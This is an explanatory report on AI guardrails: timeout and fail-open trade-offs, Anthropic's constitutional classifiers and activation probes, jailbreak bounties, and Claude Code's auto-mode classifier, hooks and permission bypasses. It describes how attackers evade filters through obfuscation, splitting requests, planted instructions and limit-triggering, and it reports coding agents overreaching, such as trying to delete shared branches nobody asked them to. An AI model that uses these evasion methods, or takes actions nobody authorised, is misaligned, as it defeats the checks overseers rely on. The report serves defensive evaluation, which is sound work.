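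| Guardrail | How it decides | Mean time per episode | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Fixed rules | 0.00 s | 80% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard | One call to a fine-tuned model per check | 0.12–0.60 s | 33–66% |
| RoboGuard | Rules that a language model adapts to each scene | 7.59 s | 82% |
| MADRA | Several models debate the instruction | 9.72 s | 22% |
| RoboSafe | A language model reasons about every action | 22.81 s | 7% |

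The ranges cover different versions of the two model-based guardrails. The 22.81 seconds is the total for many checks, so it doesn't mean a robot would wait that long before each movement.

The slower guardrails were not always better. RoboGuard took more than seven seconds and missed about as much as AgentSpec's nearly instant rules, although it reduced the harm by making the robot revise some risky plans. RoboSafe missed the least, but its low miss rate is of little practical use because it blocked 91% of the harmless instructions, compared with 3% for AgentSpec.

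PolicyGuard (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) uses a language model to check prompts for passwords, personal data and confidential business information before they reach a coding agent. The model's instructions are a plain-text policy that a security officer can edit. On 927 test prompts, half of the individual checks took no more than 0.67 seconds, and 95% took no more than 2.4 seconds.

PolicyGuard's default deadline is 10 seconds. If an operator cut it to 2.4 seconds, about 5% of checks would time out. PolicyGuard fails closed, so it would block those prompts simply because the checks were slow. By comparison, it mistakenly blocked 3% of harmless prompts in the test.

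If it failed open instead, the share of sensitive prompts that pass would rise from 3.5% to about 8.4%, assuming they are as likely to be slow as other prompts. Most of the leaks would then come from missed deadlines rather than the classifier's mistakes.

### Checks in series and in parallel

Running several guardrails in parallel can save time. For example, a chatbot might have three input checks that normally take 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 seconds, a model that takes three seconds, and an output check that takes 0.5 seconds. Each check has a five-second deadline and one retry, so it can take up to 10 seconds. The last column shows the total time if every check takes the full 10 seconds and the system fails open.

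| Arrangement | Normal time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Input checks one after another, then the model | 4.9 s | 43 s |
| Input checks together, then the model | 4.2 s | 23 s |
| Input checks alongside the model | 3.5 s | 20 s |

Running the input checks in parallel saves 0.7 seconds in normal use and 20 seconds in the worst case. A system that fails closed would stop at the first failed check, after 10 seconds in any of these arrangements. An operator can set one deadline for the whole set of checks, so adding another guardrail doesn't lengthen the worst case. Running checks in parallel doesn't make failures rarer, though, because each request still needs a verdict from every check.

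The third arrangement is the fastest, but the model receives the prompt before any check finishes. The gateway can still keep a harmful answer from the user by holding it until the checks are done. TrueFoundry runs input checks this way and cancels the model's work if one of them finds a violation. But a guardrail meant to keep a customer's card number from the model provider has to remove the number before the prompt is sent, and TrueFoundry runs such guardrails before it calls the model.

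For the same reason, TrueFoundry completes its checks on a tool call before the tool runs. An agent that makes 20 tool calls, with a check before and after each, needs 40 checks. If each takes PolicyGuard's median of 0.67 seconds, they add about 27 seconds to the task. If delays are independent and follow PolicyGuard's spread of times, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the 40 checks takes longer than 2.4 seconds. A deadline that seems long enough for a chatbot may therefore interrupt most of an agent's longer tasks.

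### Keeping a slow guardrail within limits

Some guardrails reason at length before giving a verdict, and *From Shield to Target* (2026) found that hostile content can make them do far more computation. The main defences are to limit that computation, give different users separate capacity, and return a safe result when time runs out.

An operator can protect the service by limiting how much text a guardrail accepts and how much reasoning it may write. But a guardrail that reaches a limit may not have produced a verdict. If the gateway then lets the item through, an attacker can bypass the guardrail by triggering the limit, as was possible with ModSecurity's limit on pattern matching.

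Fiddler scans up to 50,000 characters per request by default. Beyond that limit, it lets ordinary messages through unscanned unless the customer has chosen to fail closed, but it always blocks unscanned data on its way to a tool. The distinction makes sense because a tool may act on the data immediately.

Giving each customer or application its own guardrail capacity limits the damage that one user can do, because slow requests then delay only the sender's checks. When all of a company's traffic shares one guardrail service, a few very slow requests can delay everyone's checks, and a gateway that fails open will then let unrelated requests through unexamined.

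Instead of blocking or allowing every request that times out, the gateway could run a fast classifier alongside the slow guardrail and use the fast verdict if the slow one misses the deadline. A bank might accept that verdict for a question about opening hours but hold a payment until the slower check finishes or a person approves it. The fast classifier will miss more, as Llama Guard and EMBGuard did compared with RoboSafe, but it still examines the request.

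### Failing closed in practice

PolicyGuard blocks a prompt if its classifier doesn't answer in time, can't be reached, or returns a reply that is malformed or contains no recognised decision. Park and colleagues justify this by arguing that a password can't be retrieved once it reaches an outside model, whereas blocking a prompt by mistake only inconveniences the developer.

Their test also shows that this rule could block many prompts because of formatting errors alone. The classifier was supposed to reply in JSON, a standard format for structured data, but 93 of its 927 replies were invalid. The software used a fallback method to extract the decision from those replies. Blocking after each of them would have stopped about one prompt in 10, far more than the 3% of harmless prompts that PolicyGuard actually blocked.

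This made PolicyGuard usable, but it weakens the fail-closed rule, because a lenient parser might find the word "allow" in a reply that contains no decision. A model that follows the format more reliably would be a better fix. Two of the four models that Park and colleagues tested returned valid JSON every time, although both missed more of the sensitive prompts.

Blocking an action is harder to justify when a robot is already moving. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes a guardrail for robots that take their plans from a language model. An authorised person signs a mission that lists what the robot may do, with which objects, where and until when. One gate checks each proposed action against the mission, a separate gate checks whether it is physically safe, and the robot acts only if the action passes both. If a required detail is missing or ambiguous, the system rejects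 the action or asks for clarification.

The first gate follows fixed rules and doesn't call a language model, so hostile text can't make it run a long chain of reasoning. In a preliminary test of 240 attempts to mislead two models, the models proposed an action outside their mission 109 times, and the gate rejected all 109. Chepuri and Srivastava have not yet tested the design on a robot or in a full simulation.

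A robot that stops whenever a verdict is missing may still be dangerous. It could block a fire exit or leave a heavy load hanging over someone. An attacker may also want it to stop, and Chepuri and Srivastava count repeated false warnings that keep a robot idle as an attack. The trusted components in their design include an emergency controller that the language model does not control.

This kind of controller can keep a few emergency actions available, such as lowering a load or backing out of a doorway, while the gates block everything else. Engineers have to choose those actions in advance and test them carefully, because the robot will carry them out when no other check is working.

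## Anthropic's constitutional classifiers: when the filter and the model read differently

Failure settings don't help when a guardrail returns a valid "allow" after reading something different from what the model reads. Anthropic studied this problem in two papers on the classifiers that stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### Two readings of one text

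A language model first splits text into tokens, and a filter may split the same text in different places. The filter has to be much smaller than the model it guards, or checking an answer would take about as much computation as writing it. A small model usually handles fewer languages and is worse at chemistry and at decoding disguised text. The filter may also receive only the prompt or only the answer, while the model receives the whole conversation.

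Publicly known ways to exploit these differences include using unusual characters, encodings or other languages, and splitting content into parts. Normalisation, the remedy used in network security, can convert characters and known encodings to a standard form, but it can't supply knowledge or context the filter lacks.

### Turning written rules into training data

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first version of the filters. It starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. For example, the model may explain high-school chemistry but may not help purify restricted chemicals.

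A model without safety training writes requests that cover the list, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software then translates and paraphrases these examples and disguises them with known jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a prompt to get around a model's safeguards. A language model also generates new attacks. The team adds ordinary harmless text to reduce false blocks, then trains the classifiers on all of these examples.

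This training shows the classifier the same content in many forms so that it learns to recognise them all, which is nearly the opposite of normalisation. It works better when new disguises resemble the ones used in training. When Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from models of five sizes, the larger ones caught more attacks.

The system had two classifiers. The input classifier examined the prompt. The output classifier estimated, after each token the model generated, whether the complete answer would be harmful, and stopped the stream if the estimate passed a threshold. Because the output classifier did not receive the prompt, it could mistake an answer in code for harmless text. Sharma and colleagues anticipated this and trained the input classifier to block prompts that tried to set up such a code.

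### Two systems, two sets of results

Anthropic tested a prototype through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly every question in a field. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent 4,720 hours red-teaming the prototype (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

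None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. Nine reached that level on more than six questions. The highest-scoring reports often exploited the automatic grading, for example with very long answers that accumulated points, so they were probably less useful to a weapon-maker than their scores suggest.

The prototype was also unusable because it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers and a constitution limited to chemical weapons. They tested it on generated attacks with techniques absent from the training data. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, 86% of attacks succeeded against the model's safety training alone, and 4.4% succeeded once the classifiers were added. The classifiers refused an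 extra 0.38% of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19, and increased computing costs by 23.7%.

The low refusal rate therefore belongs to the practical system, which the bounty participants never attacked. Their thousands of hours of red-teaming were spent on a different one. Anthropic's later summary also mentions one universal jailbreak found in a bug bounty on the first generation of classifiers. The 2025 paper reports none, so the summary presumably refers to a later programme.

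One report in the 2025 bounty looked like a universal jailbreak at first, but its author had benefited from a bug. After the output classifier correctly flagged an answer, the software around it could still send up to 128 more tokens, or roughly 100 words.

### Judging the answer together with the question

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two weaknesses in the two-classifier design. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker splits a harmful request into parts that look harmless separately, and the model puts them together. In an output obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that the output makes no sense without the prompt. The filter fails because each classifier judges only part of an exchange that the model handles as a whole.

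These disguises also make the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard four-choice science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%. It scored 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The difference worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

Anthropic's first remedy was an exchange classifier, which assesses the prompt and then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model generates it, each time in the context of the conversation so far. This context may reveal that the prompt gave a harmless-looking word in the answer a second meaning. The existing input classifier could do this without special training.

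Cunningham and colleagues counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever an attack got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the older two-classifier system and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, which is less than half the rate. These counts are so small that if both systems were equally hard to break, the exchange classifier would still have had two or fewer of the 15 about a quarter of the time. The only attack on the exchange classifier that worked on all eight questions also took longer to find, at 100 hours, compared with an average of 27 hours for the four such attacks on the two-classifier system.

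The drawback was cost. A larger model now had to read every answer, so the filter needed 50% more computing than before.

### A cheap first stage

To reduce the computing needed, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front. It screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a stronger classifier that decides whether to block. A false alarm in the first stage only adds some computing, so the threshold can be low. OpenAI has a similar arrangement, in which the first stage looks for a topic such as biology.

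The two stages together used less than a fifth as much compute as the single exchange classifier. A more efficient second-stage model alone cut compute to a third, and screening then nearly halved that.

The weakness of this arrangement is that the second stage never examines what the first one misses. If the first stage misses a share *m*₁ of harmful exchanges and the second misses a share *m*₂ of those it receives, the total miss rate is

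*m*₁ + (1 − *m*₁)*m*₂.

If, for example, the first stage misses 2% of attacks and the second misses 5% of those the first flags, the system misses 6.9% overall. Improving the second stage could not bring that below 2%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first stage's threshold to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

In the bounty, red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, about the same rate as for the exchange classifier. None of the attacks worked on all eight questions. Experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, but only with substantial effort and automated tools.

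### Reading the model's own activations

The exchange classifier gets the full context but is still a separate, smaller model with its own reading of the text. The final design replaces the first stage with a probe, which examines the guarded model itself. As a model processes each token, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

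*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*).

Here *a* contains the activations from all layers, *w* contains the weights, *b* is a constant, and σ converts any number into a number between 0 and 1.

The probe narrows the parsing discrepancy between filter and model because it uses the model's own tokens and doesn't decode the input separately. If the model deciphers a disguised request in order to answer it, the deciphered content is likely to leave traces in the activations. In effect, the filter runs at the receiver, which was hard to arrange on a network of many computers.

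The probe also needs very little extra computation, because it reuses activations the model already computes. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Training a probe to work during streaming takes care because the training labels apply to whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange may begin with the same words as a harmless one. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. They also weight training errors most heavily where the score is highest. This penalizes confident false alarms heavily, but adds little penalty when the probe gives a low score to the harmless opening of an exchange that later turns harmful.

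On about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, the probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining the two worked better than either alone, and better than combining two external classifiers, because the probe and the external classifier tended to make different mistakes. The attacks were fixed in advance, so nobody was adapting them to fool the probe.

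The production system runs the probe on every exchange and sends suspicious ones to an external classifier. The final score gives the probe a weight of 55% and the classifier 45%. In a month-long trial alongside live traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed for Claude Opus 4 traffic. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability, which failed on at least one of the eight questions.

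| System | Computing cost (two classifiers = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per million queries | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two external stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The evidence for lower compute use is much stronger than the evidence that the probe made the system harder to break. At the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities found with two external stages, 198,000 attempts would produce between one and two on average, so finding one is little evidence of an improvement.

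Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues' version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the drop came from something other than the new architecture. The two intermediate systems also had lower refusal rates than the final one.

### What a probe leaves unsolved

A probe is a classifier, so it can miss kinds of harm that its training didn't cover. The tested probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the external classifiers. Anthropic argues that an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal activations. That is plausible, but the red-teaming tested the probe and the external classifier together, so it doesn't show how well the probe would resist attacks alone. When Anthropic researchers studied probes that use less compute in 2025, they wrote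 that the method still needed testing against attackers who adapt to it.

Only someone with access to a model's activations can use a probe, so a bank that reaches a model through a gateway has to rely on the provider or use a filter that reads the text separately. A probe's weights apply to only one model's activations, so a new model also needs a new probe.

The second stage is still a separate program that can crash or time out. Cunningham and colleagues don't describe what happens to a suspicious exchange if the second stage returns no result. The system could fall back on the probe's score, which would be better than letting everything through.

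Neither stage can detect a harmful project that someone has split across many separate conversations, so Anthropic uses monitors that look across requests. In November 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported the public beta of one such monitor for business customers whose conversations Anthropic doesn't keep. The data stays in the customer's own cloud.

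*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes another way of using the model's own reading. After each response, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The method also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. But the assessment comes after the response, so it works only as a monitor.

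*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, July 2026) reported that a new classifier for Fable 5 blocked one jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". Anthropic knew what to look for because this technique had prompted US export controls. Attackers keep finding new techniques, and the figure does not measure how well the classifier blocks those.

To find those, Anthropic built an automated red-teaming system meant to match or exceed what all its bounty participants could find together. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* declared that goal met in October 2026, after a comparison with that year's bounties on the biological-weapons classifiers. Attackers can also automate their searches, as the experts who broke the two-stage system did.

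### Eleven months with the classifiers off

Cunningham and colleagues found during development that bugs in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks, and concluded that reliable infrastructure is "a security requirement". A much larger failure of this kind was already happening when they published.

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate the answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had screened these people, often weakly. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so the classifiers left no record that could have alerted anyone.

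Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent in that period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, but nearly all came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful could have been put to both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. It also concluded that similar problems are now more likely to exist without its knowledge.

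None of the improvements in the two papers would have helped here. A bounty tests the classifiers on the route its participants use, so it can miss a route where the classifiers are off. A harmless test prompt that the classifiers should block, sent regularly through every route, would have been a better check.

### Harmful text and harmful actions

A filter can also process a text correctly but check for the wrong kind of harm. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, tested Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for harmful content, on two sets of material for AI agents. The first contained 60 tool calls, some of which broke rules on matters such as payments and privacy. Llama Guard flagged 85% of the violations and wrongly blocked 9% of the permitted calls.

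The second set came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether planted instructions can divert an agent from its task. Llama Guard flagged 54% of the planted instructions and wrongly blocked 10% of the ordinary tasks. Its miss rate was three times as high, 46% compared with 15%, at almost the same false-block rate.

Ray's explanation is that harmful-content categories only partly cover the rules an agent has to follow. An instruction to forward a file may contain nothing violent or hateful but still be harmful because the user never asked for it. AgentDojo supplied only 35 planted instructions, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 70%. The test also didn't directly compare text with actions, because Llama Guard did better on the tool calls, while the AgentDojo items were bare instructions without the surrounding task.

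In a separate test, Ray made 123 pairs in which the tool call and all the text were identical and only the source of the instruction differed. In one version the instruction came from the user, who had the authority to give it, and in the other from untrusted outside material. A filter that received only the tool call could do no better than chance.

Ray gave three general-purpose language models the full context and asked them to rate the risk. The largest, with 7 billion parameters, rated the unauthorised version as riskier in 116 of the 123 pairs. A model with 3 billion parameters did so in 15 pairs and gave both versions the same score in the other 108. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, never distinguished between the two versions.

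## Claude Code: checking an agent's actions before they run

Ray's paired tool calls showed that a filter for an agent sometimes has to know who asked for an action. This problem comes up constantly with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because it runs commands on a developer's computer. A command that deletes a folder may be what the developer asked for, or the agent may have chosen it without being asked.

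Claude Code originally asked the developer to approve most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, and it still does in what is now called Manual mode. In 2026 Anthropic added auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a research preview for Team plan customers. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By late November it was the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

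### From hook to classifier

In one case from Anthropic's log of internal incidents, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete a batch of them. In auto mode, such a command can go through several checks.

The first layer is a hook, if the developer has set one up. Hooks are the developer's own scripts, which Claude Code runs at fixed points, such as before each tool call. A hook can block the call, approve it or leave the decision to the next layer.

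Claude Code next checks the permission rules, which are patterns that allow a command, deny it or require Claude Code to ask the user first. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a matching rule usually decides the outcome immediately, and deny rules apply in every mode. If no rule matches, Claude Code approves most file reads and most edits inside the project folder, where developers can review changes through version control.

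Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and web requests. It would block the branch deletion because the request was vague, the action can't be undone, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

### What the classifier reads

The classifier is a general-purpose language model with written instructions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages, like those of Anthropic's weapons classifiers. The first stage outputs only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reads the same material and reasons before deciding whether to block the action.

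Both stages receive the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's file of standing instructions. Claude Code removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to approve an action it should block. It also removes tool results, because a web page or file may contain planted instructions.

This makes the classifier harder to manipulate but removes some context. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel a job by its number, the classifier's input doesn't show whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. When Anthropic included the missing material, the classifier got worse at recognising overreach. When given only the tool calls, it missed the least overreach but also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

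A separate probe scans tool results for planted instructions before the agent reads them. If it finds suspicious text, it adds a warning but still lets the agent read the text.

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| | False blocks on 10,000 real calls | Misses on 52 real overreaching actions | Misses on 1,000 generated attempts to leak data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
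| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut false blocks from about 850 to 40, which made the system usable. But it also let through about 11% of the overreaching actions that the first stage had correctly flagged.

The 17% is about nine of the 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed.

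In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwriting the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions, but every rewording caused more problems than it solved.

### Tests by outsiders

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack auto mode for two weeks. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the successful ones. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would destroy unsaved work.

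Apollo tested the new version on a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never received. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

That overall figure includes attacks that Anthropic had studied while making the changes. If the old version also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the other two figures imply that the new version misses nearly 8% of them, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed its attacks to find the classifier's weak points.

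Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether planted instructions could make agents do serious harm, such as leaking data or committing fraud. It made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review succeeded 5.83% of the time.

This comparison is better evidence about the models than about the filters. Even with permission checks off, 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, or about two in 2,160, so auto mode had almost no attacks left to stop. Against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, 19.03% succeeded, so Auto-review was associated with a much larger reduction. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, which may have made them more or less effective against other companies' models.

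### The classifier fails closed, but hooks fail open

When the classifier gives no verdict, Claude Code normally doesn't run the action. When a hook gives no verdict, the action normally continues to the next layer. The main cases in the documentation from late November 2026 are:

| What goes wrong | What happens to the action |
|---|---|
| The classifier is down, overloaded or too slow | It doesn't run |
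| Claude Code can't read the classifier's reply | It doesn't run |
| The conversation is too long for Claude Code's own classifier request, and shortening it fails | The user decides, or the action doesn't run if nobody can be asked |
| A hook's script crashes or doesn't exist | It continues to the rules and the classifier |
| A hook exceeds its time limit | It continues to the rules and the classifier |
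| A hook set to block on failure crashes or times out | It doesn't run |

A classifier that fails closed can stop the agent's work for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic's list of error messages describes an old fault in which an expired login token made every classifier request fail. Auto mode then denied every action it was supposed to check until Claude Code renewed the token. Claude Code now renews the token and retries.

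In many sessions, Anthropic's server now runs the check as part of the request to the main model. If the server returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, it can stop the agent's turn. If the server doesn't offer the check, Claude Code calls the classifier itself.

Claude Code makes one partial exception to failing closed, which applies when the agent delegates work to a subagent. The classifier reviews each of the subagent's actions and then its final report. If the classifier is unavailable for this last review, the report still goes through, with a note that the main agent should verify the work. Withholding the report wouldn't undo the subagent's actions, which have already happened by then.

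According to Anthropic's guide to configuring auto mode, Claude Code's list of recently denied actions omits those blocked because another safety check refused the classifier's request or because the classifier's reply was unreadable. Someone who reviewed only that list could miss frequent classifier failures.

Hooks fail open partly because of how programs report their results. When a program finishes, it returns a number, called an exit code, to whatever started it. According to Anthropic's hooks reference, 0 means success and 2 blocks the action. Any other code normally counts as an error that doesn't block, including 1, the conventional code for failure. A security script that returns 1 for a forbidden command therefore usually won't block the command.

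A typo in the script's path has the same effect, because the script never starts. Claude Code shows an error, but the action goes ahead if the later layers allow it. Hooks also have a default time limit, usually ten minutes for scripts, and a hook that reaches it doesn't block the action either.

Anthropic doesn't explain this default, but many hooks probably do minor jobs such as formatting code or logging activity. Stopping the agent whenever one of these failed would annoy people for little benefit. For hooks that enforce a policy, version 2.1.295 added a setting that blocks the action if the hook fails. Developers have to turn it on for each hook.

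When a hook fails in auto mode, the rules and the classifier still apply, but they may not cover the policy that the hook was enforcing. Suppose a company uses a hook to block all changes to its main code branch during a product launch. Auto mode allows ordinary changes to that branch by default, so if the hook crashes, the classifier will probably let them through. If the developer has turned off the permission checks, the classifier doesn't run at all.

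On Windows computers without Git Bash, a program for running Unix-style commands, some hooks block the action when they crash. If the developer later installs Git Bash, the same hooks start failing open unless they have an explicit failure setting. Unlike a script, a hook written as a function in Anthropic's toolkit for building agents blocks the call if it times out.

### How well people review commands

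Auto mode replaces a human reviewer, so its miss rate matters mainly in comparison with a person's. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read a plan more carefully than a command that comes after dozens of others. This gradual loss of attention is called approval fatigue.

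Anthropic tested whether people would approve dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers hired through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The research company recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

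| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

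The testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic was testing its own product and had an interest in the result. The testers were paid to complete tasks in a test environment, so they had less reason to read a prompt than a developer who might lose a week's work. The 13.6% may therefore underestimate how many dangerous commands developers catch in their own projects.

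The commands were probably also easier to catch than real overreach. Each was clearly dangerous and had replaced an unrelated prompt, so it may have looked out of place beside the user's request. Real overreach tends to look like a reasonable step towards the user's goal, and the classifier missed 17% of the real cases in Anthropic's earlier test. Anthropic's announcement also gives the 89% without a false-block rate, so it doesn't show how often the classifier blocked safe commands in this study.

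Even so, these limits are unlikely to reverse such a large gap. Testers who were five times as attentive would still have caught only 68% of the commands.

Anthropic also compared manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions, using real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. The sessions came from accounts whose owners had agreed to share data. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing safer work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't give the rate of harm in all sessions.

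For changes to important production systems, Anthropic still recommends that developers review Claude's actions themselves. A person who reads one command carefully may notice a consequence that the classifier lacks the information to detect, but the study suggests that few people read dozens of commands that carefully.

### Handing the decision back to a person

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code starts asking the user for approval again. Auto mode resumes when the user approves an action. Users can't change either threshold.

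Falling back to the user limits the damage from a classifier that keeps making the same mistake. It also means that if an agent keeps trying something dangerous, the user eventually decides whether to allow it. In the study, testers approved 800 of the 937 dangerous commands that auto mode blocked, or 85%. If users approved commands at a similar rate, the fallback would let most of those commands through.

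Users might catch more dangerous commands than the study's testers did. A prompt that appears only after several blocks is unusual, so they may read it more carefully than the routine prompts in the study. But nobody has published a test of these prompts. Even early in a session, when the testers were presumably most alert, they approved about 83% of the dangerous commands.

In practice, false blocks come in groups. If they were independent and occurred at the measured rate of 0.4%, three in a row would happen about once in 16 million sets of three actions. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. If so, most of the prompts from the fallback would concern harmless actions, and users would again learn to approve them.

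When the agent runs without a user, there may be nobody to ask. According to Anthropic's engineering post from March, the run ended when the agent reached either threshold. Under the newer rules, the agent keeps working without running the blocked action.

That keeps a few false blocks from wasting a long job, but it also removes a limit on how many times an agent can try. If each attempt at an overreaching action had an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier, the chance of at least one success would be 43% after three attempts and 84% after ten. Real attempts are not independent, because a classifier that blocks one version of an action will often block the next. A limit on attempts would still be useful for unattended runs.

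Claude Code is stricter about one kind of prompt, which appears when the agent tries to delete a critical folder, such as the user's home directory. The terminal asks for approval, and Claude Code denies the command if nobody answers within two minutes. After three unanswered prompts, it stops asking and denies further deletions of this kind until the user sends a new message.

### How developers turn the checks off

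According to Anthropic, developers were already starting 25% of interactive sessions in bypass mode, which turns off nearly all permission prompts and safety checks. Website owners similarly removed Cloudflare to get their sites back online, but the developers were avoiding a check that worked.

Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks. The new default does less for people who already bypass them, because Claude Code keeps the starting mode a user has chosen, although it may show one prompt offering to switch to auto mode.

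Bypass mode still prompts users before Claude Code deletes critical folders. For users who want even fewer interruptions, version 2.1.311 added the `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS` setting, which turns off that prompt too.

Broad allow rules can remove the checks without changing the mode. As of June 2026, 49.5% of people who actively used Claude Code from the command line had written an allow rule for shell commands. Some allowed every command, and many more allowed any program written in a language such as Python. That is nearly as permissive, because a Python program can delete files or send data over the internet.

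Claude Code checks allow rules before it runs the classifier, so commands that match those rules would never reach it. Auto mode therefore suspends the broadest rules while it is on and restores them when the user leaves the mode. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of such rules will always be incomplete. Before version 2.1.236, for example, the list left out rules for Monitor, a tool that can also run shell commands.

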